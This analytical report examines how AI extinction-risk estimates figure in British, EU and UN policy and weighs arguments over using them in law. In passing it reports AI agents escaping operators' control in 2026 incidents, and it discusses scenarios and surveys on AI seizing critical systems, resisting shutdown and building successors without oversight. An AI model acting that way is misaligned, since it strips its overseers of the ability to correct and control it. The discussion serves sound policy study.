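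A possible answer from Hunt's speech is that no country has an interest in losing control of its military systems. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it first. Markham's argument is stronger if control is difficult but possible, because then a careful developer might succeed where a reckless one would fail.

Other peers also doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable, and Baroness Neville-Jones called it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Nobody on 29 January challenged Strasburger's or Markham's numbers.

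Hunt cited a precedent for early action that did not depend on a forecast. In the 1980s, the Warnock committee on fertility treatment proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to write than a 14-day limit, because lawmakers have no agreed measure of when a machine has become superintelligent.

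In reply, Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not mention extinction or any of the figures. She said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years and that the government needed "evidence-based foresight". She cited the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. She would not speculate about new laws. Lord Clement-Jones had just complained that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft.

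Ministers were more willing to repeat experts' dates than their probabilities. On 26 January, the government said in answer to a question that experts still debated whether superintelligence was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Eight days later, Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). The two answers are compatible, but the second makes the matter sound much more urgent.

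### ControlAI and the superintelligence bill

Fairfax, Hunt and Foster all thanked ControlAI for its support. The campaign group has been briefing British lawmakers about extinction risk since November 2024 and says it has reached over 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* repeats the call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, but gives no probability. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. A politician who finds extinction far-fetched could still sign because of the security argument. ControlAI also wrote a full draft bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to Downing Street.

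ControlAI's *Our Campaign*, an early version of its appeal, reported 24 supporters and began with the "simple truth" that "humanity's extinction is possible". By July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign, which Baroness Berger was leading, according to Fortune (2026). The total includes members of the devolved legislatures as well as the Westminster Parliament. That total is large compared with the number of people ControlAI says it has briefed, which suggests that talking to politicians about extinction does not put most of them off. But politicians who accept a briefing are probably more open to the argument than their colleagues, and some supporters may have signed without one.

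Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary member argue briefly for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without government support.

Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The group called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

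BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* said the letter followed warnings from experts, including an Anthropic employee, of an over 10 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The employee was probably Evan Hubinger, who had just given that estimate. His estimate can explain the attention better than the bill itself, because Sobel had introduced the bill under a procedure that requires notice and ControlAI had been recruiting supporters for almost two years.

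Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured a Commons debate on restricting superintelligence. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected it on the evening of 26 October. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described it as forthcoming on 18 November. Lake argued on moral grounds that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can."

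### The British government's case in late 2026

Ministers began to sound more alarmed after AI agents broke out of their operators' control that summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, describes incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. Narayan also cited the institute's finding that, since late 2024, the hacking tasks that leading models can finish reliably have become twice as long every five months. Task length, which grows about fivefold in a year at that rate, measures hacking skill rather than the chance of a disaster.

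The government did not immediately change its policy in response to the new evidence. When Goldsmith asked about international rules for superintelligence, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office answered on 28 September that AI brought "serious risks", but that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The following month, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

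Parliamentary committees pressed for legislation on broader grounds. The joint committee on human rights wanted a comprehensive AI bill because it considered existing law unequipped for the technology, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the law, such as the lack of any power to stop a dangerous release. The committee put AI's benefits at up to £38 billion in extra output a year but described its dangers without numbers. It argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust and that the recent incidents had damaged that trust. Lawmakers who care mainly about growth could accept this argument regardless of their views on extinction risk.

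Burnham gave his own warning on 30 November, when senior members of the Commons questioned him. He said AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build their successors without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) contains neither a probability nor the word "extinction". According to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham relied on a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that companies were already using AI to build their next models, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

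He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He asked AI companies to be transparent but did not announce a law to compel them. His language was more urgent than Sunak's three years earlier, when Sunak quoted the extinction statement but called loss of control unlikely.

### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak did. She also proposed an international panel of scientists modeled on the one for climate change. But the EU had already decided to legislate. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and the European Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in June 2023.

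The pause letter, an earlier public warning, is more closely connected to the text of the Act. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the Act responded to the letter. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist claims but shared its main concern, and they promised rules written specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Parliament's June position contained such rules. The letter may have strengthened the case for them, though ChatGPT's popularity had already made their absence from the original proposal obvious.

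The AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A *systemic risk* is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Human extinction would qualify, but so would far smaller harms, as under California's SB 1047.

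The Act assigns these duties to developers based on what their models can do, not on the probability in that definition. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's main limit. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

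The Act's preamble refers to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess loss of control and three other systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

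For each of these risks, the companies must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. These estimates differ from the probabilities cited in most political debate. Strasburger told lawmakers what researchers thought about AI in general, whereas a company following the code must give the regulator an estimate for its own model and explain how it was made. But the code allows estimates in words as well as numbers, so a company can comply without stating a percentage.

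### The United Nations

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres told the council that the creators of AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Zeng Yi, who later joined Sanders's panel, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in the near and long term. Guterres called for a new UN body to govern AI and for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control.

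UN members have since set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they have not adopted binding rules on superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that Britain had helped shape the panel and the Dialogue.

When the Security Council returned to AI in September 2025, speakers warned of an "existential threat to humanity" from the misuse of AI or its use as a weapon, especially by armed forces, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Guterres said "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and demanded that people keep authority over life-and-death decisions. An advocate who cites the debate as UN support for the fear of a rogue superintelligence would be exaggerating.

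That same week, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. They gave no risk figure. Clement-Jones, who signed the call, told the Lords that more than 300 prominent people had joined him. He also said it would prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". Those conditions come from the Future of Life Institute's statement, published a month after the call, so he seems to have confused the two.

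AI company leaders appealed to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report no percentage from either man, although Amodei had given one at a conference a year earlier. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Yoshua Bengio also spoke and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

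British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said company leaders themselves were warning "in stark terms" that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. China favored shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

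Kratsios did not need to dispute how likely a catastrophe was, because Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control AI while it tried to win the race with China. A probability estimate from Amodei would have given the American delegation something to contest, but it probably would not have changed a policy based on that race.

### Why official texts omit probabilities

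Joint declarations, like open letters, need wording that every signatory can accept, and Sunak said that governments did not yet share an understanding of the risks. At Bletchley, governments could agree to the phrase "catastrophic harm" whether they thought extinction was impossible or likely.

If a law needs a probability at all, it needs one as a limit on risk. The first gap the business committee lists is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. It thinks elected politicians should decide how much risk society accepts, with advice from scientists. A threshold could be a number, like the nuclear safety limits that Russell described to the US Senate, but it would be hard to enforce until someone could measure whether a model met it.

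Scientific advisers have been reluctant to put a probability on AI catastrophe because they think the evidence is too weak. The Government Office for Science could not rule out an existential threat, and the AI Security Institute called the future of self-improving AI highly uncertain. Their caution is reasonable, but a minister who is told only that a threat cannot be ruled out has little idea how much money or political effort it deserves.

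Ministers may have a further, unstated reason for not accepting such estimates. Baroness Lloyd ended her reply to the Lords by promoting five AI growth zones and more than £500 million of investment in British AI companies. If she had accepted Markham's "10% or so", she would have had to explain why the government was encouraging the industry to grow.

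## Arguments against using the figures in policy, and the replies

Ministers and the people who draft laws have mostly left risk figures out without explaining why, but critics of the figures have given detailed reasons. The objections that are hardest to answer are that nobody can show where the numbers come from, and that a legislature cannot work out which law to pass from a number alone.

### Where the numbers come from

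Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against the figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using forecasts to justify restricting what people may do, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to companies. They argue that a state that limits freedom owes its citizens an explanation, and that forecasters therefore have to show how they reached their numbers. They know of three ways to do this and think all of them fail for extinction by AI.

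One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only about 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

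Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the risk at 33 percent, notes that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused would not settle the matter. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects such a count to imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from current technology, which is not what people are worried about.

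A forecaster can also work from a causal model. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, even though nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of models that estimate how much computing the human brain does and assume that human-level AI will need about as much. Even a perfect model of this kind would not show whether people could control such an AI.

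That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor examined what they consider the best exercise of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

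| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants also had to write down their reasons. Some imagined an AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems, or cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation but do not think it makes the forecasters' hunches better than anyone else's.

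Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, normally a guide to whom to believe, can't serve that purpose for very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 percent whenever the true figure is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the exaggeration barely worsens the second one's score under the usual scoring rules. Identifying the better forecaster with confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one common rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously and still have an excellent record.

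This argument is right about overall scores, but a more direct check needs far fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99 to the 500th power, or under 1 percent. In fact almost certainly none would happen, which would show that the forecasts were too high. This check doesn't solve the more basic problem that someone who is good at judging other rare events may be bad at judging the chance of an AI catastrophe, because it resembles none of them.

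Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and do not discuss them.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Her main reply is that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class, but governments have to judge them anyway. Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, and there have been several close calls, which is too little data to calculate a frequency. A government deciding how to support Ukraine still has to judge how likely Russia is to use nuclear weapons.

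Her best evidence comes from the weeks before Russia's invasion in February 2022. In mid-December, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34 percent. By 28 January it was 45 percent, and on 11 February it jumped to 70 percent. Over the same period, commentators wrote that Moscow "probably" would not attack, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Readers could see the danger growing from the numbers but not from the words. However, those forecasters were watching a military build-up, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, but the example does not show that it works for an unprecedented event decades away.

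Hickman's argument about language is stronger. Calling a risk "negligible", as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they discuss which policies to adopt, is still a claim about probability, only a vaguer one. She cites a study in which 23 NATO officers gave widely differing percentages for the same everyday phrases for likelihood.

People also misread the numbers. Lina Khan thought her p(doom) of 15 percent made her an optimist, but Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling it optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather advocates state the fear outright, and they call the 2023 extinction statement "admirably blunt" although they disagree with it.

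Hickman's reply establishes that a government can reasonably act on expert judgement when it has no frequency data, but not that any particular figure is trustworthy. This hardly matters for a decision to fund research or hold hearings, since a 1 percent risk would justify either step as well as a 10 percent risk would. A legislature considering whether to halt an industry needs much more to know whether the risk is closer to 10 percent or to 0.01 percent, and no published method can determine that.

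Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold their own forecasts to the same standard. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a claim about an unprecedented event, with no past frequencies to support it. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides. Their defense would be that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom, so only the advocates of restriction have to justify their estimates. But that is a principle of political philosophy that people can reject. Someone who might die in another person's experiment could equally demand that the experimenter prove it safe, as the pause letter and Stuart Russell both did.

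The incidents of the past year have not obviously changed the pair's views. In May 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* introduced their essay on the drawbacks of extraordinary intervention in response to a new technology.

### From near zero to 99 percent

Field points out that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it effectively zero. A lawmaker might decide that experts who disagree this much have nothing useful to say.

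The economist Tyler Cowen concluded from the uncertainty that society should go ahead with AI. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future one could imagine. Alexander replied that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, the lack of a base rate for what such ships do would not reassure anyone.

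Alexander is right that ignorance does not justify a probability of zero, but his own default is no better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. That rule gives extinction in the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s a 50 percent chance each, for a total of 150 percent, even though at most one of the three can happen.

A lawmaker could instead weigh the experts against each other. Someone who thinks LeCun is 90 percent likely to be right, and gives the remaining 10 percent to people who see a one in ten chance of catastrophe, ends up at 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). That is small, but far above any risk that aviation regulators would accept. However, a single extreme opinion can dominate the result, which then depends mostly on who is called to testify. A lawmaker who gave Yampolskiy a 1 percent chance of being right would also end up at about 1 percent,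 even if every other expert said zero.

The specific questions the experts disagree about are more informative. Field found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35 percent of the experts agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and 51 percent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

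In Field's survey, the least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Field takes this as a sign that better explanations would help, but it could equally be that people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it. His sample was also small, and most of the few safety researchers in it came from one fellowship program. Still, a senator can learn more by asking whether an AI would resist being switched off than by averaging estimates of 99 percent and zero, because researchers can test current systems for such resistance.

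More discussion may not bring the estimates closer together. The persuasion tournament paid people for changing others' minds, but few people changed theirs. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Neither advocates nor opponents can therefore honestly claim that experts agree, whether on a single percentage or on ruling out the danger.

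### Which catastrophe?

A single percentage can cover several quite different disasters. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, separated them for the December 2023 forum where Chuck Schumer asked everyone for a p(doom). The statement, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave no probability. It defined an existential harm as one that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. It then described three ways that AI might cause one:

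- an accident, such as a badly aligned system launching weapons;
- deliberate misuse, such as terrorists obtaining the design of a new pathogen;
- disruption of a wider balance, such as AI that finds a rival's nuclear forces and so makes a first strike tempting.

Omaar quoted a survey on such scenarios, whose organizers explained that critics had challenged the original ones and offered mostly informal alternatives, so that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". That is a serious problem for a legislator who hears "10 percent", because a single percentage doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each scenario, and each calls for a different remedy. If most of the risk comes from accidents, the remedy is better testing. If it comes from terrorists, controlling access to models and laboratory materials would do more good, and if it comes from nuclear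 instability, the remedy is diplomacy.

Omaar compared the fear of superintelligence to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Serious physicists wrote papers about this, the collider started up, and nothing happened. But physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. AI has no such reference class, which weakens the comparison.

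Omaar still thought senators should take the danger seriously. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, and plan for when someone builds it. She preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate change, because a panel working from so little research might produce only a "brittle consensus".

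Forecasters can fix part of the problem by stating the outcome and the date, as the persuasion tournament did with extinction by 2100. The median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts still differed about eightfold, so vague wording does not explain all of the disagreement. Making a question precise can also make it less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, to which forecasters gave a 96 percent chance. Its writers had defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science so that the question could be decided. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent but thought it gave policymakers almost no information.

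It can also be unclear whether a forecast already assumes that governments will act. If it does, a low number is no reason for them to do nothing. Another reader of their essay pointed out that someone estimating the risk from asteroids can leave out human action. With AI there is no risk without human action, and companies already work on controlling their systems because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI policy. That goes too far, since budget forecasters face a similar difficulty and deal with it by assuming that current law stays in place. An expert could likewise give one estimate assuming Congress does nothing and another assuming it passes a particular bill. Krueger's figure at the Sanders panel, which applied "if we don't do anything", was a start on the first kind of estimate.

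### Money and motives

Some opponents dismiss the figures because of who promotes them. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt found that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had put more than $1 billion into the cause. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, the organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

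Sacks called this "propaganda money", but the total also covers work to study and reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy has funded technical research, including some at AI companies. Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked. In China, 83 percent of people polled saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of any donor's influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks.

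Shared funding does matter when legislators weigh how many groups support a position. The Daily Wire listed grants that the investor Jaan Tallinn made on the advice of one fund, including $516,000 to Encode and $2 million to the AI Policy Institute. Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 1047, and the institute commissioned polls that showed support for the bill. The shared funding is not evidence that either group was wrong, but a legislator who heard from both should not treat them as wholly independent, just as letters from several trade associations with the same large members are not independent.

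The Daily Wire made a different accusation in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. It called the episode "an op" meant to advertise the power of Anthropic's product and to bring in regulation that would cripple its competitors, a strategy known as *regulatory capture*. Its main evidence was that officers of three groups funded by Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with any third party. People who have worried about AI for years may well share a striking post about it immediately without planning to, and the post itself attacked Anthropic. The Daily Wire also thought the concerns deserved to be taken seriously.

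The largest sellers of AI have generally played down the risk of extinction, though they would have the most reason to play it up if frightening people were good for sales. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips and gained more than almost anyone from the boom, has said he never worried about the technology.

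Sam Altman's record also fits the marketing theory poorly. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he described superhuman AI as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He played the danger down as the company grew, whereas the theory predicts that he would have played it up. The warnings may still have helped OpenAI in its early years, when it presented itself as the careful alternative and needed to attract researchers and donors.

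The charge of regulatory capture is stronger. When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI was ahead of its rivals, and a leader can obtain a license more easily than a newcomer. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, and Altman later turned against requiring approval before release. The charge fits Anthropic better, because it cautiously supported SB 1047 and has continued to ask for rules. However, SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic too, and it exempted small companies, which regulatory capture usually harms. A company can sincerely fear its own technology and also see an advantage in regulation, so its lobbying record alone cannot establish its motive.

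Individuals who lose money by speaking out are harder to accuse of self-interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the policy and he kept the shares, but he did not know this would happen when he refused. It is less clear what Coxon gave up. The Daily Wire mentions reports that his Anthropic shares will not vest, but his holdings in OpenAI are not public. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger. A sacrifice like Kokotajlo's is good evidence that someone believes the warning, but sincere people can still be badly wrong about a probability.

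Adelstein told Roytburg that a danger is no less serious because rich people believe in it. He is right about arguments and experiments, which anyone can check regardless of who funded them. But a bare risk figure comes with no method to check, so listeners can rely only on the speaker's judgement and honesty, and it is fair to ask about both. Advocates who lead with Amodei's percentage invite those questions more than they would by leading with a test result.

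### From a number to a law

Even if everyone agreed on the probability, a legislature would still need to know how much of the risk a proposed law would remove. For extinction, the expected number of American deaths that a law averts is the probability, times the fraction of the risk the law removes, times the population of about 340 million. A law that removes 1 percent of the risk averts 340,000 expected deaths if the probability is 10 percent (0.10 × 0.01 × 340 million), and 340 if the probability is 0.01 percent.

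| Probability of extinction | Law removes 0.1% of the risk | Law removes 1% | Law removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34,000 | 340,000 | 3,400,000 |
| 1% | 3,400 | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| 0.01% | 34 | 340 | 3,400 |

These are averages over possible futures. In nearly all of them the law saves nobody from extinction, and in a few it saves everybody. The table also shows that a mistake about the law's effect changes the result as much as a proportional mistake about the probability. A law against a 10 percent risk does as much good on average as a law ten times as effective against a 1 percent risk.

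Public argument has concentrated on the probability of catastrophe, but the effect of a law on that probability is at least as uncertain. Yoshua Bengio suggested to senators a hundredfold cut in the risk from rogue AI, which would remove 99 percent of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think some laws would increase the risk. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that licensing and bans on openly available models would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. Many services would then depend on the same models and share their flaws, fewer outsiders could do safety research, and everyone would be unprepared if a model leaked. If they are right, a higher probability of catastrophe makes such laws worse, because they would aggravate a larger risk.

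Shulman and Thornley published a fuller version of the calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They considered a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing up to $400 billion over ten years, with at most about $10 billion of that for AI. They assumed that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. After heavy discounting for the delay, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

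The whole argument depends on the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a thousand versions of the present world and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They call that a low bar, and it may be, but it is another personal judgement. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because they show that most of the spending would pay for itself by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19, whose frequency people can estimate from history.

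Shulman and Thornley's calculation does avoid one common objection. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. If extinction is infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* makes the same comparison more rudely, suggesting that a billion-dollar campaign for the original wager "might be more honest". Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today or soon to be born, and they value those lives at the figures agencies use for road safety, so their calculation involves no infinite value. They also reject the infinite version as a basis for policy, because voters would never accept the sacrifices it would require.

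When the value at stake is finite, a very low probability of catastrophe can change how much a country should spend to prevent it. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, works out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* when a country should spend nothing. He starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. The lives at stake in that half are worth about 60 percent of a year's national income. He then assumes that spending a full year's income would remove half of the removable risk, which over ten years gives an effectiveness of 5. Spending is worthwhile if the value of those lives, as a share of annual income, multiplied by the effectiveness exceeds 1, and here the product is 3 (0.6 × 5). If the risk is only 0.1 percent, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero at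 a 1 percent risk if spending is a fifth as effective.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of other assumptions. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Advocates and opponents of spending could therefore both cite the model accurately. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* finds that even the tournament's low estimates can justify high spending if cost-effective measures exist.

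These results concern spending, and a ban would do harm that the calculation leaves out. If AI leads to better medicine, delaying it will cause deaths too. Jones found in earlier work that when AI also reduces mortality, people might rationally accept a fairly large risk of extinction to get it.

### Deciding without an agreed probability

A legislature can instead ask how high the probability would have to be for a law to be worth its cost. At $11.8 million a life, the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, a law that removes 1 percent of the risk and costs $1 billion breaks even at a probability of about 0.0025 percent, or one in 40,000. A law with the same effect that costs $400 billion breaks even at about 1 percent. Members who disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent can therefore both vote for the cheaper law. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point,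 writing that it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". The method still requires an estimate of the law's effect, and it fails if the law might make things worse.

Judging each policy by its worst possible outcome is a poor rule here, although it would avoid probabilities. It would favor almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction, however unlikely extinction was, which is Pascal's wager again. It might also fail to settle whether to restrict AI, since Narayanan and Kapoor describe a route by which restrictions lead to catastrophe.

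Their own proposal is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be correct. *AI as Normal Technology* lists quite a few:

- more research on AI risks, and more technical expertise in government;
- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems;
- protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers;
- compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and early warning systems;
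- stronger defenses against dangers already identified, such as cyberattacks.

People who fear extinction could support everything on this list, and many do. The 2024 right-to-warn letter called for whistleblower protection, and SB 1047 would have required incident reports. Hickman objects that "compatible with a range of possible estimates" leaves the range unstated. A reader of the 2024 essay added that policies should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be *high*. Nobody would regret having reporting rules, but they would be a weak response to a 20 percent chance of extinction.

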